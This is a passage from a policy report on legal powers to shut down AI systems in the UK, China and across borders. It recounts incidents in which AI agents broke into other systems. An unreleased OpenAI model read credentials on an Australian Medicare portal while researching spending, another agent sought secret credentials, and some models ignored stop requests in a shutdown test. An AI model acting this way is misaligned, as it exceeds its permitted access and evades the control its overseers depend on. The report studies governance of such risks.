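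An operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones or ordered compensation. Computer Weekly reports that operators would have received as much notice as possible before a shutdown, but the text requires only written notice of action the minister has already taken. Both the notice and the right to go to court apply to the enforcement powers, not to the original shutdown order. Operators could still have challenged an order through judicial review, the ordinary procedure for contesting government decisions, but courts rarely award compensation there. The clause itself gives no rights to the data centre's other customers, such as an online shop that lost a week's sales because of another customer's rogue AI agent.

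Parliament would have had a chance to comment sooner than Congress would under the American bill. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, giving reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. MPs could have criticised the order, but the clause did not give them a vote on whether it should continue.

### The Lords amendment and the government's refusal

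The Commons completed its first examination of the bill on 16 June and sent it to the House of Lords without the power Sobel had proposed. MPs also voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required ministers to publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

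The idea returned in the Lords after news of the attack on Hugging Face. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctions. He called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and said the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers wanted a "vital safety net".

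On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 11 September, the government rejected the proposed kill switch. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, as quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), adding that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the cyber bill and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Officials said they were still considering "targeted interventions" for the most serious risks.

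### Whether models abroad defeat a British power

Both of the spokesperson's claims are true, but they are about a different proposal. NC12 would have let a minister stop particular machines in Britain, not turn AI off. It also differs from blocking access, which means preventing people in Britain from reaching a model over the internet, wherever the model runs. Closing a data centre stops the computers themselves, so it can stop an attacker in another country who is renting British machines.

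Whether models elsewhere matter depends on where the attack is running.

| Where the AI system is running | Who is under attack | Effect of a British shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One British data centre | A British hospital | Stops the agents, at least until the attackers find another model or another host |
| Data centres in Britain and abroad | A British hospital | Removes some of the computing power, but the provider's software may move the work to its foreign sites |
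| Only abroad | A British hospital | None |
| One British data centre | A foreign hospital | Would stop the agents, but NC12 might not permit the order, because the compromised network probably has to be one that British law protects |

The government's objection is decisive in the third case and has some force in the second. Those cases may well be the most common, because Britain has no domestic developer of leading general-purpose models and an application that runs in one country often calls a model in another. Discussing European businesses in TechRadar, a ThoughtSpot executive warns that a server's location reveals little about who controls the rest of the system. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the criticism that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology.

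But a power that works in only some emergencies is still useful. Britain also has the greatest responsibility and the least help in the first case. If agents are attacking a hospital from a data centre in Slough, no foreign government can send officials to the building. Even if a similar model existed in Virginia, Britain would have reason to shut down the machines in Slough, but it would also have reason to keep watching for the attackers afterwards.

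The government does not apply its own objection consistently, either. By 4 September it had tabled amendments on "vendor-related directions" (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). These would let a minister order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's goods or services if they created a risk to national security. The supplier could be foreign and could provide the service from abroad. Such an order to an electricity company would not prevent the supplier from selling the same product in France or Brazil. Ministers proposed the power anyway, because the aim is to protect the electricity company. A kill switch for British data centres would have a similarly limited aim.

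There were better objections to the proposal. Closing a data centre would harm everyone else who depends on it, and attacks are difficult to trace. The tracing problem arose again in November, when hackers disrupted the online services of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The department announced the disruption on 27 November and later confirmed a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, but the government had not publicly identified the tools or the attackers. If officials did not know which AI system was involved, the minister could not have known which data centre to close. Payments also continued as normal, so it is doubtful that the attack posed a catastrophic risk.

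### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel has also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence. Journalists can easily confuse it with NC12, the proposed shutdown power, because Sobel and the campaign group ControlAI are behind both.

According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would forbid the development of AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting work leading up to such systems. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek an international agreement aimed at a worldwide ban.

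The last duty responds to the problem the spokesperson raised in September. A single country that refused to join could defeat a ban, so the argument about other countries is much stronger against this bill than against NC12.

NC12 does mention superintelligence, which adds to the confusion. ControlAI suggested that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define the term. But the definition appears only in a list of subjects for the government's six-monthly reports. A system meeting it would not have given anyone a power or duty to stop anything.

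Neither measure is close to becoming law. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual legislators, such as Sobel's, very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time and the government usually doesn't support them.

### What the government proposed instead

On 12 October, a month after the refusal, the government promised to explore stronger protection for hospitals, utilities and other essential services, and to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects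 of AI. She objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

The government tabled a new clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and detailed regulations and a consultation with industry will follow.

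Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published in the online magazine UnHerd, that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She reasons that the bill already covers "critical suppliers", companies on which essential services depend. If an energy company uses a model, she writes, the developer could become a critical supplier, even if it is American or Chinese or has only published the model's weights.

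Miller describes a narrower power in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC. He writes that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. The two accounts may be compatible, since Miller describes when officials could act and Smith whom they could question. If both are right, a developer in California might have to explain to British officials how its agent disrupted a power station in Kent. Neither writer describes a power to make the developer stop the agent.

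Ministers have struggled to explain what the clause would cover. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example in November, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller criticises the clause for leaving out near misses. His company, HelmGuard, found that one of its own agents had tried to obtain secret credentials from its live systems, but its defences blocked the attempt. Because no incident followed, the clause would not apply, and any report would be voluntary. Miller has a commercial interest because HelmGuard works in AI security, but the warning that OpenAI missed in May is a reason to take near misses seriously.

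The bill's general reporting duties may do more to speed up a response. Regulated companies, including data-centre operators, would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duty also covers significant incidents that have weakened a system's security but not yet interrupted the service. An operator that found hostile agents on its machines might therefore have to tell the authorities within a day, whereas H.R. 9917 would allow an AI company 15 days. It is less clear what the authorities could then order.

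Ministers might have more power than the September statement implies. Part 4 of the bill lets them give directions to individual regulated companies, which will include large data centre operators, for national security purposes. A minister might be able to use such a direction to order an operator to disconnect a dangerous AI system. If so, the government has kept something close to a last-resort shutdown power. But a direction to switch off a customer's model, or the whole building, would invite a legal challenge over whether Parliament had intended anything so drastic. NC12 would have removed most of that doubt and required operators to practise shutdowns.

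By early December the bill was near the end of its passage, but both Houses still had to agree on the same text before it could become law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The government intends to add a commitment to review whether the rules should cover its own services, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The measures listed there do not include a power to shut down AI systems or data centres.

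### British growth policy and the reasons for the refusal

Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin's petition *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS* asked the government to stop granting planning permission for data centres and large battery installations outside AI Growth Zones. The government has chosen these zones for clusters of data centres, and helps developers there to obtain electricity and planning permission. On 17 September, six days after it rejected the kill switch, the government refused any pause and called data centres and batteries "vital for growth".

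The two refusals may reflect a single policy of letting nothing threaten the construction of data centres, but this is an inference. The timing fits, and other governments commonly describe data centres as strategic assets. However, the petition was about farmland, landscapes and the sources of developers' money, so the government did not discuss emergencies in its reply. Nor did it mention growth or investors in its September statement on the kill switch.

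The government also supports powers that could deter investors, which suggests that growth was not its only motive. In the same reply to the petition, it said that a 2021 law already lets it intervene in data centre purchases on national security grounds. The vendor amendments would add to its powers. Mondaq reports that Lord Holmes, a peer who has proposed dozens of changes to the bill, warned that ministers could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing them.

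The government may also have rejected the proposal to avoid provoking American AI companies, because it relies on their goodwill to learn about new models. The AI Security Institute has no legal right to inspect a model before release. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to approved American organisations, according to LBC. By October the institute again had early access to major American models, IT Pro reports, but the companies could withdraw it. Peers have proposed giving the institute statutory powers, including inspection and enforcement. However, NC12 would have placed duties on data-centre operators, so developers who did not run their own data centres would have had no duties under it.

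Smith fears that regulation would make Britain lose access to the best models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no general AI law and no kill switch, so something other than a shutdown power must explain its figure. But the figure suggests that companies treat Britain as a market they can serve later, which gives ministers a reason for caution.

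Burnham has moved closer to Sobel's language. On 30 November he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and he wants the G20 countries to agree on safeguards that include being able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. To keep a promise to step in, a government would seem to need some means of stopping a system in its own territory. Burnham may think such means are worth having only if other countries adopt them too, which would be consistent with the September statement. Or he may be relying on the general directions in Part 4.

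Ministers said they rejected the proposal because it would be ineffective, since models also exist abroad. No public document shows that they were instead protecting investment or their relations with American companies. A narrower amendment could test their explanation. It could apply to a single AI system instead of a whole data centre, and include a proportionality rule and an expiry date. This would cost investors very little, so if ministers refused it for the same reason, their explanation would be harder to accept.

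## China's approach to stopping AI services

Chinese officials have been able to order AI services offline since August 2023, when the country's rules on generative AI took effect. They designed most of these powers to control what the services tell the public, not to stop an agent that escapes its operator. The government also wants people to use AI throughout the economy as soon as possible.

China has no single AI law. Work on one has stalled, and Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) describes a shift towards a more flexible framework. Officials who want to halt a service must therefore look to the 2023 rules, the Cybersecurity Law, and the 2026 rules on human-like chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, coordinates much of the enforcement.

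### Registration and suspension under the 2023 rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), translated in AGORA, apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service for generating text, images, audio or video. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This test is based on the service's influence over people, whereas California and New York define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

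Registration has become routine. In late 2025 the CAC announced that companies had filed 73 more generative AI services and registered another 35, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. In an emergency, an official could use the records to find whom to call about a particular chatbot. The records would be much less useful against unidentified agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

Once a service is running, its provider has the first duty to act. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the regulator. If a customer uses the service to break the law, the provider must take measures such as a warning, restriction or suspension.

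When the provider itself breaks the rules, any penalty set by another law applies. If no other law sets one, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or give it a deadline to correct the fault. If the company refuses, or if "the circumstances are serious", they order it to suspend the service. The rules don't define "serious" or limit how long a suspension can last, and they set no fine of their own.

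If a public coding assistant started breaking into banks' computers, an official could probably treat the break-ins as a serious breach of the rules and suspend the assistant at once. The rules don't mention such a case, but they forbid infringing other people's lawful rights and require providers to keep their services safe and stable. The official could not use them against a model that a company keeps for its own research, such as a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's research prototype, because the rules exempt organisations that have not offered their AI to the public.

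For services based abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures". In practice, this would usually mean blocking access in China, while the model would keep running elsewhere.

### What the Cybersecurity Law punishes

The Cybersecurity Law also covers in-house systems, because it applies to anyone who owns or runs a computer network. Its latest amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, affirm state support for AI, raise fines and extend the law's reach abroad, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new article on AI, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to supporting research and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop an AI system.

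Older parts of the law allow officials to close services, but mostly for other reasons. A company can lose its app or operating licence for failing to remove prohibited content, but faces only correction orders, warnings and fines for failing to protect its network or respond properly to an attack. Officials can also suspend a business that refuses to check its users' real identities, but the law lists no such penalty for a company whose poor security lets an agent damage other people's computers.

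The table sets out the main powers in the three texts. Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million.

| Power | Trigger | What officials can do | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rules | A breach for which no other law sets a penalty | Order a correction; suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious | None |
| Cybersecurity Law: prohibited content | Failure to stop or delete it | Suspend the business, close the app or revoke the licence, if the company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious | 10 million yuan |
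| Cybersecurity Law: poor security | Failure to protect a network or handle an incident | Order a correction and issue a warning | 10 million yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law: incident response | A security incident; for a summons, a significant risk is enough | Require measures to contain the harm; summon the head of the company | Same as for poor security, if the company also breached those duties |
| Cybersecurity Law: network restrictions | A need to protect national security or public order, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet) | Temporarily restrict communications in a region | None specified |
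| 2026 rules on human-like AI | A breach for which no other law sets a penalty | Suspend new registrations; order the service to stop if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious | 200,000 yuan |

The content powers and the 2026 rules protect political control, public morals and users' health. The security powers cover attacks and accidents of every kind. Officials could use them after a loss of control of an AI system, although they were not written for that purpose.

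Incident response is the most promising of these powers. During an incident, the authorities can require a network operator to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to stop the harm from spreading, which would seem to include switching off the agents responsible. They can also summon the head of a company over a risk alone, whereas H.R. 9917, the American kill-switch bill, requires an incident first.

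The power to restrict communications is the broadest. It would let the government impose something like a regional version of the internet shutdown that Thinh Nguyen considers the only sure way to stop an agent. But cutting off a city would also disconnect its hospitals, and copies of the agent elsewhere would keep running.

The law also requires the CAC and the regulators of critical industries to write emergency response plans that grade cyber incidents by the harm they cause, and to hold regular drills. If an incident grows into a public emergency, China's general emergency law also applies. These provisions do not mention AI, but they cover it because it runs on networks.

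### Emergency stops in the AI Safety Governance Framework

China's clearest official statement on stopping an out-of-control AI is version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary. Two bodies under the CAC, one that drafts technical standards and one that responds to computer emergencies, published it in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities contributed to it.

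An appendix lists loss of control first among its principles and calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker usually trips automatically, for instance when an agent contacts a server outside its permitted list. One-click control would let a person stop the system immediately. A circuit breaker would have suited the July attack better, because OpenAI's staff did not realise for a week that they needed to stop anything.

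The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The first version appeared in September 2024. By January 2025 the standards body had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by autumn 2025. But labelling is much easier to specify than an emergency stop, and it serves the government's long-standing interest in controlling information.

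China may next adopt a national standard for grading AI risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version of the framework sorts these risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The standards body, TC260, has invited organisations to help write the grading standard. Regulators could later make the framework's suggestion mandatory by requiring a tested stop control for the highest levels.

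A Chinese rule on stopping AI after a loss of control would first have to define that term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes a system that no longer follows its rules or people's wishes from a situation in which people can no longer manage the system. A rule based on the first meaning would cover everyday mistakes, as the U.S. bill H.R. 9917 does, while the second meaning is closer to the emergency that a stop control is for.

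The Communist Party may also understand control in its own way. Sheehan and Singer describe its fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If the party thinks this way, it would see a model that criticises the leadership and one that ignores a shutdown command as related problems, although filters can deal only with the criticism.

### The human-like AI rules of July 2026

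The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published rules on human-like AI on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services, such as virtual companions, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a service, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

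China's biggest chatbots withdrew features before the deadline. The features were "agents" in a loose sense: chatbots with a fixed name, character and style, many of them created by users. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, gives the details for two companies:

- ByteDance told users of Doubao on 3 July that its agent feature would go offline on 15 July. They would lose access to the related data after 15 October.
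- Alibaba announced the next day that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July, and its other agent functions on 15 July.

Tencent's Yuanbao had already done the same in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The evidence doesn't fully support the word "forces" in that headline. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", and press accounts don't mention an order from a regulator or any article of the rules cited by either company. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features that earned little. Given the timing, the rules are still the most likely main reason for the shutdowns.

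Protecting minors was probably a major consideration. Popular characters included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, and it would be very hard to keep all the teenagers among them away from romantic characters created by other users. Doubao's notice directed people to a separate companion app, so the service moved rather than disappeared. ByteDance can check ages there without checking everyone who uses Doubao for other tasks.

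Alibaba withdrew more than the rules seem to require. The rules exempt work assistants, customer service and education unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction, but Alibaba took all of Qwen's agent functions offline. A restriction on part of a service led the company to withdraw much more of it, as also happened when Anthropic withdrew two models in June.

The fines are too small to explain why such large companies complied. The maximum of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, applies only when a breach has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. An order to stop the service would cost a company far more. App stores must also check that human-like services have completed their safety assessments, and can suspend or remove those that break the rules. This gives regulators a way to cut off new downloads without the developer's help, although people who already have the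 app may be able to keep using it.

The rules also contain two duties to stop. A provider must end a conversation promptly when the user asks to leave, and may not keep the user talking. A provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service must also take action, such as restricting functions or suspending the service, without waiting for an order. The second duty is close to what supporters of shutdown laws want, but it applies to companion chatbots, and the rules generally exempt work assistants. A coding agent with access to a company's servers is much more likely than a companion chatbot to cause the kind of damage seen in July.

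### AI Plus and open-weight models

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI throughout society. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, describes a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to new uses, which lead to more innovation. It argues that growth will last only if companies build safety into the process. Sheehan and Singer judge that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk, in both official statements and actions.

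AI Plus makes emergency stops harder, even if the government keeps all its legal powers. An official can suspend a model without much thought if a factory uses it only to write marketing copy, but once the model also schedules production and checks for faults, suspending it stops the factory. As the policy succeeds, officials will want more evidence before they order a shutdown, and the country will need fallbacks more.

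Open-weight models are harder to stop because nobody can recall them after publication, and the Chinese government has generally supported them. Framework 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. It warns that a flaw in a published model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train malicious models. It proposes only better assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

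The 2023 rules can apply to a company in Shanghai that runs a published model as a public service. They may not apply to the model's developer, since publishing weights for download is arguably not offering a service that generates content. They give the CAC no control over copies in other countries, such as the copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in.

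China has strong powers over AI services but has not discouraged developers from publishing their models. California's vetoed bill would have done so for the most dangerous models. China has accepted less control over its models, probably because open ones widen its influence by helping its companies win users abroad, and reduce its own reliance on American technology.

### A runaway agent under Chinese law

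China's regulatory powers and its companies' compliance, along with its government's reputation, support the argument that it is better placed than other countries to stop dangerous AI. Regulators can require providers of AI services to the public to explain their training data and algorithms and give technical help, whereas METR's investigators needed an invitation from OpenAI. Providers must act on some problems without waiting for an order. Officials can choose measures ranging from a summons to a suspension. In July, the largest companies withdrew popular features without publicly resisting.

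The July withdrawals are weak evidence of how well a shutdown would work in an emergency. The companies had 96 days from the rules' publication to the deadline and knew exactly which features to remove. The features did not resist removal, copy themselves or attack anyone.

A harder test would be a Chinese version of the Hugging Face attack, in which a developer in Hangzhou is testing an unreleased model and its agents break into a hospital's network in Chengdu. The 2023 rules would not apply, because the company has not offered the model to the public, and neither would the rules on human-like AI. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the hospital must respond to the intrusion and report it, as must the developer if it has noticed. Once the authorities trace the agents to the developer, they can require it to contain them, and it would be unlikely to refuse.

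Tracing the agents could still take days, as it did in July. The developer's engineers would also need a working control, which the framework recommends but does not require. Such a control may matter more for Chinese models than for American ones, since the three models that most often ignored verifiable stop requests in ShutdownMod's command-line tasks were all Chinese.

China is therefore probably better placed to shut down a known public service quickly. There is no good evidence that it is better at detecting a runaway system, and it cannot shut down some capable models because Chinese developers have published their weights. A country that wanted to copy China's approach would do best to adopt its requirement that providers suspend risky services themselves, and to extend that requirement to workplace assistants and in-house models.

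Copying China's powers over AI content would be a mistake. Adam Thierer's main fear about an American kill switch is that a government would use it against speech, and Chinese law explicitly links shutdowns to speech. The 2023 rules begin their list of prohibited content with material that incites subversion, and a company that keeps spreading such material can lose its licence under the Cybersecurity Law. China controlled online speech long before it regulated chatbots, so its example does not show that every shutdown power leads to censorship, but it does show why the grounds for a shutdown order need to exclude a model's political output.

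## Shutdown across borders

A government can give orders only to the people, companies and machines within its reach, but the parts of an AI service are often in different countries. A developer may train a model in Texas, keep copies of its weights in data centres on three continents and sell access almost everywhere. A national off switch therefore stops only some parts of the system. For example, a Chinese regulator can suspend a chatbot in Shanghai but has no authority over a copy of the same model in Frankfurt.

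### A US model, an Irish data centre and an Australian agency

Suppose an Australian government agency pays to use a model that an American developer runs in a data centre near Dublin. The agency has built an agent on this model to check benefit claims. The agent's harness, the program that calls the model and acts on its answers, runs on the agency's own servers in Canberra. The agent then starts cancelling valid payments.

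Australia can stop this faster than anyone else, because the agency's staff can switch off the harness or cancel its access key without anyone's permission. If other departments might have the same problem, the federal government can tell them all to stop using the product, as it did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025. The model in Dublin would keep serving its other customers, which is reasonable if only this agent has gone wrong.

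The Australian government would have much less power to stop agents that belonged to somebody else. If criminals were using the same model to attack Australian hospitals, the government would have no account to cancel. It could ask internet providers to block the addresses behind the attack, but the criminals' harnesses might run on rented machines in a dozen countries. Blocking can also cut off unrelated websites. In 2013 Australia's corporate regulator took down more than 1,200 of them while trying to block one fraudulent site.

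The machines are in Ireland, where officials with a court order could have the data centre's operator disconnect them. An EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires member states to let regulators give data centres and cloud companies binding instructions during an incident, though Ireland missed the 2024 deadline for writing it into national law. The Irish government could not withdraw the model under the AI Act, which puts the European Commission in sole charge of general-purpose models. A withdrawal by the Commission would cover supply within the EU, so the developer could arguably stop serving customers in Dublin but keep serving Canberra from the same data centre. If Irish officials disconnected the machines, the developer's software might reroute the agency's requests to Virginia.

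The developer is in the United States and can unload the weights from every machine it controls, so an American order could stop the model in Ireland and everywhere else at once. The United States has no statute written for this purpose, since H.R. 9917 is still a bill, but the export controls it used in June 2026 fit this example because the agency is a foreign customer. The Commerce Department could cut off the Australians and leave American users connected, and Australia would have no formal say.

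| Government | Who must obey it | What it could stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Its own agencies; Australian internet providers | The agency's agent, and some hostile traffic | The model, for every other customer |
| Ireland, with the EU | The data centre's operator; a developer that sells in the EU | The machines near Dublin; supply within the EU | Copies in other countries |
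| United States | The developer | Every copy the developer controls | Published or stolen copies, and software that agents have left on other computers |

The positions would reverse if the developer had published the weights and the agency ran its own copy. No order from Washington could shut down that copy, but Australia could turn off the computer running it.

### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

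In June 2026 Australia was in the weaker position, as the victim of a system it was not using. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the model, during internal training and evaluation, to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the model reached medical records or individual patient data.

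According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after learning of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public in late September and raised it at the United Nations General Assembly.

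A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and written to technical people instead of ministers.

Kwon apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. The Australian government could not have ordered a shutdown in June because it did not know about the breach, and by September the damage was nearly three months old. Better monitoring of the portal or a prompt warning might have helped, but a legal power to switch off the model would not have.

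The hearing also showed how much influence Australia has over a company based in California. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Australia, promised to set up a local task force and undertook to report future breaches immediately, even with incomplete information. It now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. Kwon said this had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Cutting the delay from twelve weeks to two days is a real improvement, but Australia was not OpenAI's only reason to change. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended.

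All of this depended on OpenAI's co-operation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and an Australian parliamentary summons has little force in California. The government is still considering whether the breach broke Australian law. It probably has more influence as a customer and lawmaker, since AI companies want it to relax copyright rules so they can train on Australian books and music. But it also wants those companies to invest in Australia, so it has a reason not to push them too hard.

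The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. For a country in Australia's position, such a duty is more useful than a shutdown power, because a warning helps defenders no matter where the AI is running. The law would need to cover any company whose agents enter Australian systems, even if the victim is not a customer, and Australia could enforce it most easily against companies that earn money there.

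### When a foreign government holds the switch

Many European organisations worry more about a foreign government shutting down an AI system they need than about being unable to shut down a foreign one themselves. Kelly reports that 74% of respondents to a Proton survey were worried about losing access to services, and some ranked this above ransomware. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, says the UK has handed foreign powers "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. Proton and Civo both sell alternatives to American services, so they profit from this fear.

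Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold roughly 70% of the European cloud market. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court itself. That July, Microsoft cut off services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

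AI services can also be cut off from abroad, as British customers discovered when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. A European ministry can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Running its own copy removes the risk of a cut-off from Washington, but it also means the developer can't help in an emergency. If a fault in the model causes its agents to attack a hospital, the ministry must notice the fault and stop its copy without the developer's help. A policy that encourages public bodies to run models on their own computers should therefore require them to maintain their own stop control.

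### Nvidia's chips and the alleged remote shutdown

A country that runs its own models still depends on chips, and Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. In July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to satisfy American export rules. The CAC cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence.

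When Nvidia denied building any kill switch or backdoor (a hidden way into a system) into its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypted telephones. The chip let officials listen in, but a researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the project failed. The example supports Reber's claim that a built-in government control is dangerous, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia's H20 chip lacks one. Outside inspectors would also struggle to prove that, because a chip has tens of billions of transistors and Nvidia can update the software that controls them.

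China had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but the American interest in remote controls was real. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, described plans for a bill that would make chips report their location and refuse to start in places where they weren't licensed for export. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and other members introduced that month, would require only the location check. It would also have the Commerce Department study further security mechanisms, so officials could still propose a disabling function later.

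Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers tried to add parts of several chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

### How a location check differs from a kill switch

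One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In 5 milliseconds a signal can travel about 1,000 kilometres there and back, so a chip that answers within that time must be within 500 kilometres of the server.

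If the server is in Singapore, an answer that fast shows the chip isn't in China, since even the island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be 3,000 kilometres away in southern China or near the server on a congested network.

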